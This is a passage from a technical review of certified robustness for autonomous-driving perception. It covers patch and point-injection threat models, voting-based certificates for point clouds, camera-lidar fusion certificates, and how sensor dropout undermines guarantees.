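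Jacob and colleagues tested the method on MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 classes, using a patch covering 2% of the image. Average precision on clean images fell from 91.1 to 85.3. The guaranteed average precision under attack was 41.8, which rose to 44.9 when the verifier took patch positions into account. The certificates also limit false alarms, since they cover invented labels as well as missing ones. When the method guaranteed that the model would find half of the labels, it also guaranteed that 56% of the model's output labels would be correct.

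However, the output doesn't include positions. The label "pedestrian present" is correct whether the person is on the pavement or in front of the car, so a vehicle could use these labels only to check another model.

### Certified and uncertified defences in 2025

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Only two of the defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, had certificates, and they were by then four and three years old.

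The uncertified defences performed well against known attacks. Patches designed to hide people reduced the detectors' average precision for people to 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, uses a generative model to find patches. It raised average precision to 76.5 and took 71 milliseconds per image. Its lowest score for any combination of attack and detector was 55.8. But attacks designed with knowledge of the defences could still bypass many of them.

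These scores can't be compared directly with ObjectSeeker's 10.3% for a patch on the object, because NutNet's score was measured against a fixed collection of patches, while 10.3% is a lower bound for all possible patches of the given size. A vehicle could use both types of defence, but the certificate would hold only if the combined system kept every box that the certificate guarantees.

### From one frame to a moving vehicle

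A certificate applies to one image, but certificates for successive frames together cover the sequence. If a cyclist has a certificate in each of ten frames, no single patch can hide the cyclist in any of them, even if the patch is a screen whose content changes from frame to frame.

The published figures don't show how often this happens, because the tests treat images separately. ObjectSeeker's certification rate for patches near the object is 48.9%. If certificates in different frames were independent, an object would have one in all ten frames only 0.08% of the time, and in at least one frame 99.9% of the time. If the same objects had certificates in every frame, both figures would be 48.9%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figures probably lie between these extremes. *DetectorGuard* leaves video to future work.

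Whether one certified frame is enough depends on the tracker, the software that links boxes from successive frames into a path for each object. Suppose a tracker accepts an object after three detections in a row. Three certified frames guarantee three boxes that overlap the object, but with T at zero, one box might cover a wheel and the next the whole image, so the tracker might not link them. The boxes could also lead to wrong distance estimates. If a system estimates distance from a box's height, a box covering only the upper half of a car would make the car seem twice as far away. False boxes, which neither detector defence rules out, could cause further tracking errors.

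Processing delay also increases the distance at which detection must begin. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. If the camera takes 10 images a second and the defence takes 40 milliseconds to process each, the third detection comes 0.24 seconds after the first image, during which the car travels another 3 metres. The first of the three certified frames must therefore be taken at least 19 metres from the obstacle. ObjectSeeker takes 771 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card, so processing three images in sequence takes 2.3 seconds and increases the required distance to 48 metres.

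Both detector defences certified large objects more often than small ones, and a pedestrian at 48 metres appears only 40% as tall as at 19 metres. Certificates may therefore become available only when it is too late to brake, although the patch also grows in the image as the car approaches. In physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, printed patches were most effective at close range, and average precision rose from 60 to 85 as the distance increased to 9 metres.

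To guarantee the vehicle's behaviour, engineers would have to combine the certificates with a controller that stays safe for every output the certificates allow. For a stationary obstacle, they would have to prove that enough certified frames arrive before the braking point and that each guaranteed box covers enough of the obstacle to show that it is in the car's path. Weaker certificates could suffice if the controller braked for every alarm and for any box that touches the car's lane. But an attacker could then stop the car with a patch that makes the detector report a nonexistent object, and DetectorGuard's false alarms would stop it even without an attacker.

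## Certificates for point clouds

Most published certificates for point clouds apply to models that label a cloud containing a single object, such as a chair or a car. They guarantee that the label will not change as long as an attacker adds, deletes or moves no more than a certain number of points, anywhere in the cloud. Driving is harder to certify because the model must first find the objects in a full lidar scan, and an attacker may control thousands of points in one region.

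### Voting over random samples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduced the first certificate that covers added and deleted points as well as moved ones. The method draws many random samples of k points from the cloud, labels each with an ordinary classifier, and outputs the most common label. A sample that contains none of the attacker's points gets the same label as before the attack, so the certificate depends on how many samples the attacker can affect.

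Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k points from n. If the attacker moves r of the n points, the share of samples containing at least one of them is

1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

At worst, all these samples switch from the leading label to the runner-up, so the leading label must be ahead by more than twice this share.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of objects in 40 classes, using 2,048 points per object and 16 points per sample. Moving 30 points affects 21% of the samples, so the top label must lead by more than 42 percentage points to be certified. Moving 87 points affects more than half of the samples, so the certificate can't cover more than 86 moved points even when the vote is unanimous.

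Deleted points are less of a problem than moved ones. Every sample still consists of original points, so the runner-up can't gain votes, and the lead only has to exceed the share of samples that the deletion eliminates. For 50 deleted points, the required lead is 33 percentage points, compared with 66 for 50 moved points.

There are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible samples of 16 points, too many to count every vote, so PointGuard draws 10,000 of them and estimates the vote shares with a margin of error. Its guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with an error probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per object. A system that classified ten objects a second would issue 36,000 certificates an hour, of which three or four could be wrong. If a certificate is wrong, an attack within the certified budget might succeed, even if the object's current label is correct.

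### Voting over disjoint groups

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed the randomness. It assigns each point to one of m groups using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the point's coordinates into a seemingly random number. The remainder after dividing this number by m determines the group. A classifier labels every group that contains points, and the most common label is the final prediction, with ties going to the label that comes first in a fixed order.

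Fixing PointGuard's random numbers would also make it deterministic, but a single added point could then change every sample. In PointCert, an added point affects only the group it joins.

To derive the bound, let M₁ be the number of votes for the leading label and M₂ the number for the runner-up. Let τ be the largest number of groups that one change can affect. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, so τ = 1. Moving a point can affect both the group it leaves and the group it joins, so τ = 2. With t changes, the attacker can affect at most τt groups and, at worst, switch all their votes to the runner-up. The leading label still wins if

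M₁ − τt ≥ M₂ + τt + δ,

where δ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certified budget is the largest whole number that satisfies this:

t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂ − δ) / 2τ⌋.

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With several rival labels, the one with the largest M₂ + δ determines the budget.

Suppose 80 groups vote for "car" and 15 for "van". If the attacker can only add points, or only delete them, the budget is 65 / 2 = 32.5, rounded down to 32. After 32 additions, the worst possible result is 48 to 47, and "car" still wins. One more addition could make it 47 to 48. If the attacker moves points, the budget is 65 / 4, rounded down to 16, and the worst result is again 48 to 47. The tie rule makes no difference here. An attacker who deletes 16 points and adds 16 others can affect as many groups as one who moves 16.

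Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any given vote, they construct a classifier that produces this vote and an attack that changes the result with one more point than the bound allows. Certifying a larger budget would require some knowledge of how the classifier behaves.

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues divided 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25. Even if all 400 groups agree, the budget can't exceed 200 added points or 100 moved ones. More groups would raise this limit, but the classifier would have fewer points per group to recognise the object from. Training the classifier on such small groups gave the best certified accuracy. For users who can't retrain it, they add a second network that reconstructs the whole object from each group. This worked better than using the classifier alone, but not as well as retraining it.

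### Certified accuracy at different budgets

The table shows certified accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Defence | Points per object | Changes allowed | Share of points | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, samples of 16 | 2,048 | 30 moved | 1.5% | 69.7% |
| PointGuard, samples of 16 | 2,048 | 50 deleted | 2.4% | 73.4% |
| PointGuard, samples of 16 | 2,048 | 100 deleted | 4.9% | 64.3% |
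| PointGuard, samples of 16 | 2,048 | 150 deleted | 7.3% | 53.5% |
| PointGuard, samples of 256 | 10,000 | 50 of any kind | 0.5% | 0% |
| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | 50 of any kind | 0.5% | 79% |

An undefended classifier had 0% accuracy when an attacker moved 30 points. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to every point and takes a vote over the noisy copies, also certified no objects against 30 moved points. Its certificates cover only small total displacements, so they don't cover an attacker who can move even one point anywhere in the cube that contains a ModelNet40 object, a distance of up to 3.5 units.

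PointCert's lead over PointGuard depends partly on the size of PointGuard's samples. Zhang and colleagues chose samples of 256 points so that both defences would have similar accuracy without an attack. With samples this large, moving 50 of the 10,000 points affects 73% of the samples, so no certificate is possible. Smaller samples would tolerate more changes but reduce accuracy on clean objects. The comparison is fair for users who need that level of clean accuracy, but it doesn't mean that PointGuard always fails when 50 points are moved.

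Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned indoor objects in 15 classes, with and without the background around each object. They published curves of its certified accuracy but no numbers for particular budgets.

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, a method for a different threat model. The attacker may shift every point slightly but can't add or delete any. FreqCert's certificates on ModelNet40 end at a total displacement of about 0.12 units.

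### Why a point budget doesn't cover a region

A small region can contain any number of points. If an attacker fills a box 10 centimetres wide with false points, the hash function scatters them across the groups because their coordinates differ slightly. With 400 groups, 400 false points would reach about 253 groups on average, which is too many for a certificate.

Attackers could inject up to 4,200 points by 2023 and 16,000 by 2025. 4,200 points placed at random would almost certainly land in all 400 groups. A guarantee against that many added points would need at least 8,400 groups, which would leave a ModelNet40 object with about one point per group. A guarantee against 16,000 points would need 32,000 groups, more than three times the number of points in the object.

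Deletions cause the same problem for the proof, though they may do less harm in practice. If an attacker deletes one quarter of an object, each of PointCert's groups loses about six of its 25 points. The remaining 19 are spread over the other three quarters, so many groups may still get the correct label. But the proof assumes that every changed group gets the wrong label, and the deletion changes nearly all of them.

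Objects in real lidar scans also have far fewer points than the objects in these tests. If a detector divided a whole VLP-16 scan into 400 groups, each would hold at most 72 points. A car 30 metres away produces only 15 to 30 returns, so it would appear in at most 30 groups, usually as a single point, which is too little for any detector to recognise it.

### Dividing space into cells

The alternative is to group points by location. If each group contains the points in one cell of space, a small patch can affect only a few votes, however many points the patch contains. However, each vote is then based on only part of the object. One cell may contain a wheel and another a piece of the roof, and neither is enough to tell a car from a van.

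Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues, in *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, found a compromise. They divide space into voxels, pick k of the occupied voxels at random and classify the points inside them. Each vote then combines several parts of the object. The certificate uses the same calculation as PointGuard, but it counts voxels instead of points. If the object occupies V voxels and the attacker can affect A of them, the leading label needs a lead of at least

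2 × [1 − C(V − A, k) / C(V, k)].

Suppose an object occupies 100 voxels and each sample contains 16 of them. If three voxels are affected, 41% of the samples contain at least one of them, so the leading label must lead by 82 percentage points to be certified. With four affected voxels, the share rises to 51%, and no lead is large enough. This limit of three voxels is restrictive, because even a tiny cluster can touch eight voxels if it lies where their corners meet. However, the number of points in the cluster does not affect the certificate.

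The proof counts only voxels that were occupied before the attack, but an attacker can also put a cluster in empty voxels. The required lead also covers this case. In the example, three newly occupied voxels increase the number of possible samples by 67%. Even if all the new votes go to the runner-up, the leading label keeps its original votes, and its lead of 82 points is enough for it to still win. The same holds for other numbers of voxels whenever a certificate is possible.

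Denipitiyage and colleagues measured accuracy under particular attacks, not certified accuracy. The attacks added either a single ball of points or as many as three clusters to ModelNet40 objects with 1,024 points each. As the ball grew to 500 points, their method's accuracy stayed at about 75%, while PointGuard's fell to about 45%. This suggests that grouping by location helps against dense clusters, but it doesn't give a lower bound on accuracy under other attacks. A certificate would also need a margin of error like PointGuard's, because the experiments used 10,000 random samples instead of counting all possible samples.

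Another option is to remove one part of space at a time. *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides the space around an object into eight equal parts and classifies eight versions of the object, each with one part missing. The defence is meant for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data, and it has no certificate. Each version shows most of the object, so it is easier to recognise than a few voxels. But a cluster that lies inside one of the eight parts is still visible in seven versions, so a majority vote may give the wrong label. CloudFort instead looks for telltale patterns in the eight predictions.

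PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking could provide a proof for point clouds, because its argument doesn't require an image. The defence would delete all points in one volume, then in pairs of volumes. An object would get a certificate if the classifier labelled it correctly no matter which two volumes were deleted. The volumes would have to overlap so that at least one contained the whole corrupted region. CloudFort's eight parts don't overlap, so none of them completely contains a cluster that crosses a boundary.

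### Feature masking on a full lidar scene

These methods all classify isolated objects. There appears to be no published certificate against corrupted regions for detection in a full lidar scene, although a limited search can't rule one out. Chandorkar and colleagues observed in July 2026 that even studies without certificates are rare for lidar-only detectors, and that the existing ones cover older models. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies detectors that combine cameras and lidar, but only against semantic transformations, such as rotating an object, not against arbitrary changes inside a region.

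Robust masking could be adapted to lidar if the detector arranges the scan in a grid, such as a range image or a bird's-eye view, so that a compact region affects a compact block of features. Lang and colleagues emphasise that PointPillars, for example, processes its bird's-eye-view grid using only the two-dimensional convolutions used in image networks. Engineers could therefore count the features a patch can affect in the same way as for a camera image.

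They would also have to limit receptive fields, as BagNet does for images, and remove any step that connects distant parts of the scene. For instance, if a detector accepts only a fixed number of occupied pillars, an attacker could inject points in one place and push real pillars elsewhere out of the input, an effect the window formula wouldn't account for.

The following figures are calculations, not published results. They assume a network with receptive fields 17 cells wide and a stride of 8, as in the BagNet example for camera images.

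In the range image, suppose the attacker controls a sector 5 degrees wide, at all heights and distances. On the Waymo grid that Zhang and colleagues use in ATLAS, this sector covers 37 columns. The window must therefore be

⌈(37 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 7

feature columns wide and cover the full height of the map. This is about 2% of the features. The window must also be able to wrap around the seam of the image.

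On the bird's-eye-view grid, suppose the attacker controls a box 2 metres long and 2 metres wide, at any height. With cells 16 centimetres wide, the box can touch 14 cells along each axis, which gives

⌈(14 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 4

features along each axis, or 16 in total. If the grid covers 80 by 80 metres, the map has 61 by 61 features, and the attacker can reach 0.4% of them.

A 5-degree sector is much harder to cover on this grid, because when it runs diagonally, the smallest rectangle around it covers most of a quadrant. But the windows in robust masking don't have to be rectangular. The proof requires only that the collection of windows is fixed, that one of them contains every feature the attacker can reach, and that the defence removes the window with the most evidence. Engineers could therefore use wedge-shaped windows on a bird's-eye-view grid.

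The small percentages are misleading because the important quantity is how much of each object is left. A car 4.5 metres long, seen from the side at 20 metres, covers about 95 columns of the range image and touches up to 14 feature columns. A 5-degree sector over one end of the car lets the attacker erase the evidence in seven of those feature columns, and the mask can then remove the other seven, leaving nothing. At 10 metres, the car touches up to 26 feature columns, and 12 would remain after both losses.

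The bird's-eye-view example has the same problem. The car touches at most 6 × 4 = 24 features. The 2-metre box can reach 16 of them, and the mask can remove the remaining eight. Even a half-metre box can reach nine features, which would leave only six of the 24 after masking.

The second loss comes from protecting against false objects. If an attacker creates a false car whose features all lie inside one window, the mask can remove all of its evidence, but it can also remove all the evidence of a real car of that size. A defence against hidden objects alone doesn't need to remove the strongest window, and DetectorGuard, for instance, doesn't. With its approach, seven of the 14 feature columns would remain for the car at 20 metres, and the defence could raise an alarm if those were enough to detect an object.

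### Pillars that vote on detected objects

The closest existing lidar design is the local objectness predictor, which Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, developed to remove false cars from a detector's output. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary detector outputs its boxes.
2. The defence divides the scene into pillars 1 metre long and 1 metre wide.
3. For each pillar that overlaps a box, a small network predicts from the points inside whether they belong to a real object.
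4. The defence keeps the box only if the share of pillars classified as real exceeds a threshold, such as 50 or 60%.

The network also receives each point's distance from the sensor. Nearby objects normally have a higher density of points than distant ones, and Xiao and colleagues assume that an attacker can inject at most 200 points. This isn't enough to imitate a typical car 5 to 10 metres away, where a false car would be most dangerous. A fixed rule based on density would reject some real cars, because a nearby car partly hidden behind another can also have few points. The network therefore learns the relationship between distance and density from examples.

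Xiao and colleagues tested the defence on KITTI scans with three detectors and three attacks. The attacks optimised injected points, copied sparse real cars or simulated a purpose-built roadside object. In most cases the defence removed at least 70% of the false cars, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30%. On clean scans, the share of detected cars that were real rose by 2.8 to 7.1 percentage points. In a driving simulation with the Apollo software, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to zero, and the defence added about 9 milliseconds per scan.

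One attack optimised the injected points against both the detector and the defence. It succeeded about 45% of the time against undefended PointPillars, and between 13% and 22% of the time with the defence, depending on the version. The defence makes this attack much harder but gives no guarantee, so a better attack might succeed more often.

Each pillar's vote depends only on the points inside it, so a corrupted region can change only the votes of the pillars it overlaps, as a certificate requires. But a false car can lie entirely inside the attacker's region, where the attacker controls all the votes, so the defence works only if the injected points look different from those of a real car. The limit of 200 points is also out of date. The false cars in ATLAS, for example, have up to 1,000 points, which could give them a much more realistic density.

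Counting votes could still guarantee that the defence won't delete a real car. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, aligned with the grid, overlaps at most 6 × 3 = 18 pillars. An attacker who controls a box less than a metre wide can affect at most four of them. If the network classifies all 18 as real on the clean scan, at least 14 remain, well above a 50% threshold. This guarantee applies only if the detector still outputs the same box, so it doesn't cover attacks that hide the car from the detector.

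## Certificates for camera and lidar together

A defence that uses the lidar scan alone can't recover a car once an attacker controls all of its returns. A camera supplies evidence from outside the corrupted scan, so adding one could make a certificate possible. The argument has three premises:

1. The attacker can corrupt only one of the two sensors.
2. The intact sensor is good enough to find the object alone.
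3. The fusion step, which combines the data from both sensors, doesn't let the corrupted sensor override the intact one.

### What two sensors can guarantee

The simplest fusion step that satisfies the third premise runs a separate detector on each sensor and reports every object that either detector finds. If both detectors find a car in clean data, an attacker who corrupts one sensor can't hide it, however large the corrupted region is. Suppose the camera detector finds 80 of 100 cars and the lidar detector finds 90 of the same 100. Both detectors must then find at least 70 of the cars, and the system can certify those against hiding.

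The same rule helps if the attacker can corrupt a limited region in both sensors, provided each detector has its own certificate. A car remains in the output if either detector certifies it. If the camera detector certified 40 cars and the lidar detector 30, the system would certify between 40 and 70. This is hypothetical, because there appear to be no published lidar detectors with such certificates.

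The drawback is that an attacker can add a false car through either sensor. Requiring both detectors to agree would prevent this, but the attacker could then hide a real car by corrupting one sensor. No other rule solves both problems, because the two attacks can produce identical input. If the camera shows a car and the lidar shows an empty road, an attacker may have erased a real car from the scan or added a false one to the image. A scan alone can't reveal a fully covered car for the same reason.

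The system can still raise an alarm when the detectors disagree, which gives certified detection. A third sensor would allow recovery by majority vote, as long as the attacker corrupts only one sensor and the other two are correct.

### Testing the premises

An attack may affect one sensor or both. A laser aimed at the lidar can leave the camera image unchanged, and a flat sticker changes an object's colours but hardly its shape. A solid object affects both sensors. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) demonstrates this with an adversarial object on the roof of a vehicle, designed to affect the image and the scan consistently. Such an object lies in the same direction from both sensors, so it can obscure the same part of the scene in the image and the scan.

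The camera is also a weak substitute for the lidar when a vehicle needs exact positions. *COMMIT* lists the average precision of four detectors for 3D boxes around cars in KITTI, at its moderate difficulty level. MonoCon, which uses only the camera, scores 19.0%, and SECOND, which uses only lidar, scores 78.4%. CLOCs, which combines SECOND with a camera detector, scores 80.7%, and FocalsConv, which also uses both sensors, scores 85.2%. The measure penalises misplaced boxes, so a camera-only detector may detect many more cars than MonoCon's score suggests. Those detections might be enough to trigger an alarm, but not to replace the lidar's boxes.

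Fused detectors often can't use the intact sensor when the other is corrupted. Cao and colleagues' removal attack defeated three fused systems even though the images were unchanged. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that a limited number of false lidar points above a car can hide it from a fused detector, also with an unchanged image. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports that most fusion methods fail on disrupted lidar input, though a different training method made them more robust.

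Attacks on the camera alone can also fool a detector that fuses camera and lidar data. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), Park, Liu and colleagues altered camera images to make a fused detector miss real objects and report false ones, even though its lidar data was correct. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023) argues that a fused detector is only as robust as its most vulnerable sensor. Its attack goes through the camera, which many consider less important than lidar but is cheaper to attack.

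The cause may be how these systems weight their sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. They applied eight kinds of distortion to the images, including motion blur and the effect of an extra lens, and three to the radar data. Moderate camera distortions severely reduced performance, while the radar attacks had smaller effects, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' heavy reliance on detailed camera features and to steps that filter out radar points or give them less weight. Corrupting a sensor with little influence does little harm, but such a sensor also can't correct errors from the other one. The distortions generally affected the whole image, so the results are evidence about the fusion step and not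 about robustness to small patches.

A fusion step that reports every object either detector finds avoids this problem by design, but it also reports more false objects. This is one reason engineers prefer fusion methods that weigh the evidence jointly.

### Several overlapping lidars

A second lidar is a better substitute for the first than a camera is, because it measures distance equally well. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested one, two and three simulated VLP-16 sensors on the roof of a vehicle. In the two-sensor version, the second sensor sat about 7 centimetres above or below the first. In the three-sensor version, the extra two sat 55 centimetres to either side of the first. The Autoware driving software merged the point clouds and passed them to a version of CenterPoint that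 divides the scene into pillars.

The dataset contained 3,115 scenes in a digital copy of Tokyo's Shinjuku district. One attack moved up to 400 of a target's points by 1 to 3 metres, and the other deleted a sector up to 40 degrees wide. Both affected only the central lidar. The table shows how much the extra sensors reduced the success rate of full-strength attacks on cars, compared with a single lidar.

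| Attack | Two lidars | Three lidars |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 400 points | about 75% lower | about 83% lower |
| Deleting a 40-degree sector | about 65% lower | about 83% lower |

Moving 400 points reduced the share of cars detected to about 30% with a single lidar, but the share stayed above 99% with two or three. These figures are difficult to reconcile with the table, because an attack that leaves 99% of cars detected should have a success rate close to zero. Adding lidars clearly weakens the attack, but the exact size of the effect is unclear. The pedestrian results are inconclusive because CenterPoint found fewer than 5% of pedestrians with a single lidar even without an attack.

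The extra lidars help because the merged cloud still contains their points when the attacked sensor's points disappear. Merging would not give the same protection against injected points, because those would also remain in the cloud. Lee and colleagues did not test injected points or an attack on several lidars at once. They note that an attacker would need a spoofing device for every lidar that can see the target, and they know of no published attack that coordinated several devices. A mirror or an adversarial object needs no such coordination, because all the lidars see it.

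### MMCert: sampling each sensor separately

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a certificate that covers attacks on both sensors at once. The attacker may change up to r₁ elements (for example, pixels or lidar points) of the first sensor's data and up to r₂ of the second's. Like PointGuard, the defence votes over random samples, but each sample contains k₁ of the first sensor's n₁ elements and k₂ of the second's n₂.

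Sampling the sensors independently means that the chance of avoiding all the changed elements is the product of two chances:

Q = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] × [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)].

As with PointGuard, the required lead is twice the share of affected samples, here 2(1 − Q), after allowing for sampling error. The certificate also covers added and deleted elements, with slightly different formulas.

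For driving, Wang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI Road, where the model labels each pixel as drivable road or not. Each input pairs a colour image with a depth image, both 1,242 by 375 pixels. They split the 289 images with public labels into 231 for training and 58 for testing. Each sample contained 9,000 colour pixels, or 1.9% of the image, and 1,000 depth pixels, or 0.2%. They trained the model on similarly sparse inputs and drew 100 samples per test image.

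Wang and colleagues compared MMCert with randomised ablation, an older method that combines the pixels of both images in one list and draws 10,000 from it. The two methods had similar accuracy without an attack, but the paper's curves show higher certified accuracy for MMCert at every combination of budgets. On a second task, recognising emotions from video and sound, MMCert certified more than 40% of test clips when the attacker could change eight image frames and eight audio frames, while randomised ablation certified none.

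The formulas allow only small budgets for the road test. Even if all samples agree, neither method can certify a change that affects more than half of them. The table gives the largest budgets within this limit.

| Attacker's budget | MMCert | Randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in both images | 31 colour and 31 depth pixels | 32 colour and 32 depth pixels |
| Four times as many depth pixels | 24 colour and 96 depth pixels | 12 colour and 48 depth pixels |

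MMCert doubles the limit when the attacker has more control over depth, because it samples so few depth pixels that most samples contain none of the changed ones. With equal budgets, separate sampling doesn't raise the limit, so MMCert's advantage there must come from something else, such as its fixed number of pixels per sensor, which makes the samples more alike and the model's predictions more stable.

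The margin of error lowers the limits further. With 100 samples and 465,750 pixels to certify at once, the equal budget falls to roughly 20 pixels per image, far fewer than the 1,024 in the 32-by-32 patch common in tests of camera defences.

Sampling whole blocks instead of single pixels would suit a corrupted region better. Suppose each sensor's data consists of 100 blocks, each sample keeps five blocks per sensor, and a patch can touch up to four. If the attacker corrupts one sensor, 19% of the samples are affected, and the label must lead by 38 percentage points. If the attacker corrupts both, 34% are affected, and the required lead rises to 68 points. Adding a second sensor that the attacker can also corrupt therefore strengthens this kind of guarantee only if it increases the label's lead by more than the required lead rises.

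### COMMIT: certificates for a car that moves

*COMMIT*, a 2025 conference paper, certifies detectors that combine camera and lidar data to predict 3D boxes around objects. It covers movement of the car ahead, not corrupted regions. The attacker can rotate the car by up to 30 degrees in either direction or place it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away, and both sensors record the moved car correctly. The certificate guarantees either that the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 or that its box overlaps the true one with an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

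The method adds random noise to every pixel and every point coordinate, runs the detector many times, and takes the median of each output. It divides the range of rotation into steps of 0.1 degrees and tests 1,000 noisy copies at each step. To cover the angles in between, it measures how much the image and the scan change within a step. Let Mₓ and Mₚ be these changes, and σₓ and σₚ the strengths of the noise in the image and the scan. The median confidence at any angle within the step is at least the confidence at percentile

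Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

at one of the tested angles, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, with Mₓ = 0.1, Mₚ = 0.05 and both noise levels at 0.25, the square root is 0.45 and the percentile is 33. If the 33rd percentile is above 0.8 at every tested angle, the car is certified for the whole range. The same calculation limits the position and size of the box.

The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, assuming that the data change no more within a small step than between its two ends. *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material* supports this assumption by comparing randomly chosen pairs of views, but does not prove it for every scene.

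The tests used the CARLA driving simulator, with 62 scenes for each type of movement and images of only 64 by 87 pixels. All four detectors found every car in the unmodified scenes. The table shows the share of scenes with a certificate for detection and, after the slash, the share with one for box overlap.

| Detector | Sensors | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 30° | Distance 10–11 m | Distance 10–15 m |
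|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% / 0% | 75.8% / 0% | 64.5% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7% / 100% | 50.0% / 53.2% | 67.7% / 79.0% | 61.3% / 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 54.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The headline results for rotations up to 30 degrees are 100% certified detection and 53.2% certified overlap, but they come from different detectors. FocalsConv always detects the car but has no certificate for the position of its box. CLOCs is the only detector with both kinds of certificate in every column.

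Fusion doesn't always improve the result. For rotations up to 20 degrees, the lidar-only model SECOND had certified overlap in every scene, while the fusion model CLOCs had it in only 69.4%. SECOND's detection scores of zero should also be read with some caution, because its boxes were often accurate when its confidence was below 0.8. A lower confidence threshold might have changed the ranking.

These certificates require a simulator that can show the car at every tested angle and distance. A vehicle on the road receives only one view, so it can't repeat the calculation for the scene in front of it.

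### The claim of more than 60%

*Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews certified defences for images and point clouds. Its abstract suggests that certified fusion "may successfully defend multi-sources attacks" with a certified accuracy above 60%, but does not link the figure to a dataset, an attack or an attack budget.

Among the fusion results above, the closest match to the 60% figure is CLOCs in the distance test, where certified detection ranged from 61.3% to 67.7%. This match is a guess based on the numbers, and Yin and colleagues may have drawn on other work. If it is correct, the 60% applies to a moved car in a simulator, with no false data in either sensor. MMCert does allow false data in both sensors, but on road images it covers only a few dozen altered pixels. Neither result supports a certified accuracy above 60% against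 a patch in the image combined with a falsified sector in the scan.

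## Sensor dropout and the premise that the rest of the input is intact

All of these certificates assume that the data outside the corrupted region are exactly what the sensor would have recorded without an attack. But sensors also lose data when they are not under attack. Sensor dropout ranges from single missing lidar returns to a whole sensor going blank, and the losses often fall outside any certified region. The guarantee then no longer holds, though the model may still give the right answer.

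### How data goes missing

In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) catalogued the main causes of lidar dropout and simulated them on recorded scans. Dark cars absorb much of the laser's near-infrared light, so the sensor receives few returns from them. To simulate this, they deleted 75, 85 or 95% of the points on vehicles and bicycles. A film of water on the road also weakens reflections, so they deleted every ground point whose simulated signal fell below the sensor's noise level.

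Dust and insects stick to the sensor until someone cleans it. Kong and colleagues simulate this by deleting 16, 32 or 48 randomly chosen beams from a 64-beam lidar. A real smudge would probably block a more compact group of directions.

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on its way out and back. A return from distance r keeps a share e^(−2αr) of its strength, where α depends on the density of the fog. With α = 0.02 per metre, a return from 50 metres keeps e^(−2), or 14%. The droplets also reflect light, and if their reflection is stronger than the solid surface's, the sensor records a false point in mid-air. Fog therefore moves points as well as deleting them. Snowflakes have a similar effect.

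The table sorts these faults by extent and gives the kind of certificate that could cover each one.

| Fault | Extent | Threat model that could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or mirror-like object | local | a range of angles that contains all the affected returns |
| Smudge on the lidar cover | local | a range of angles that contains the smudge |
| Dirt on a camera lens | local | an image patch that contains the dirt |
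| Dead lidar beam | a thin ring around the vehicle | a range of angles 360 degrees wide and one beam high |
| Light snow | scattered | a point budget, if few points change |
| Wet road | scattered over a wide area | a point budget, but only a very large one |
| Dense fog | global | none of those described so far |
| Blank camera or lidar | global | corruption of one whole sensor |

A certificate covers a local fault inside its region because an attacker could have deleted the same data. But the fault then counts as the one corrupted region that the certificate allows. If a smudge covers the left of the lidar's view and an attacker deletes a sector on the right, the scan has two corrupted regions, which the certificate doesn't cover. Similarly, if a certificate allows one corrupted sensor and the lidar goes blank, the certificate no longer covers a sticker that corrupts the camera image.

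### Three ways to lose the guarantee

In the simplest case, the sensor loses data outside the certified region. A certificate for a scan x covers only A(x), the set of scans an attacker could produce from it. If x was taken on a dry street, a scan of the same street after rain differs from x all over the road. The new scan isn't in A(x), so the certificate doesn't apply to it, however large the model's margin was on x.

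Losing returns can also use up the certificate's margin. If the vehicle calculates a new certificate from the wet scan, the missing returns no longer violate a premise, because the certificate now applies to that scan. But the scan contains less evidence for the correct answer, perhaps too little to withstand an attack.

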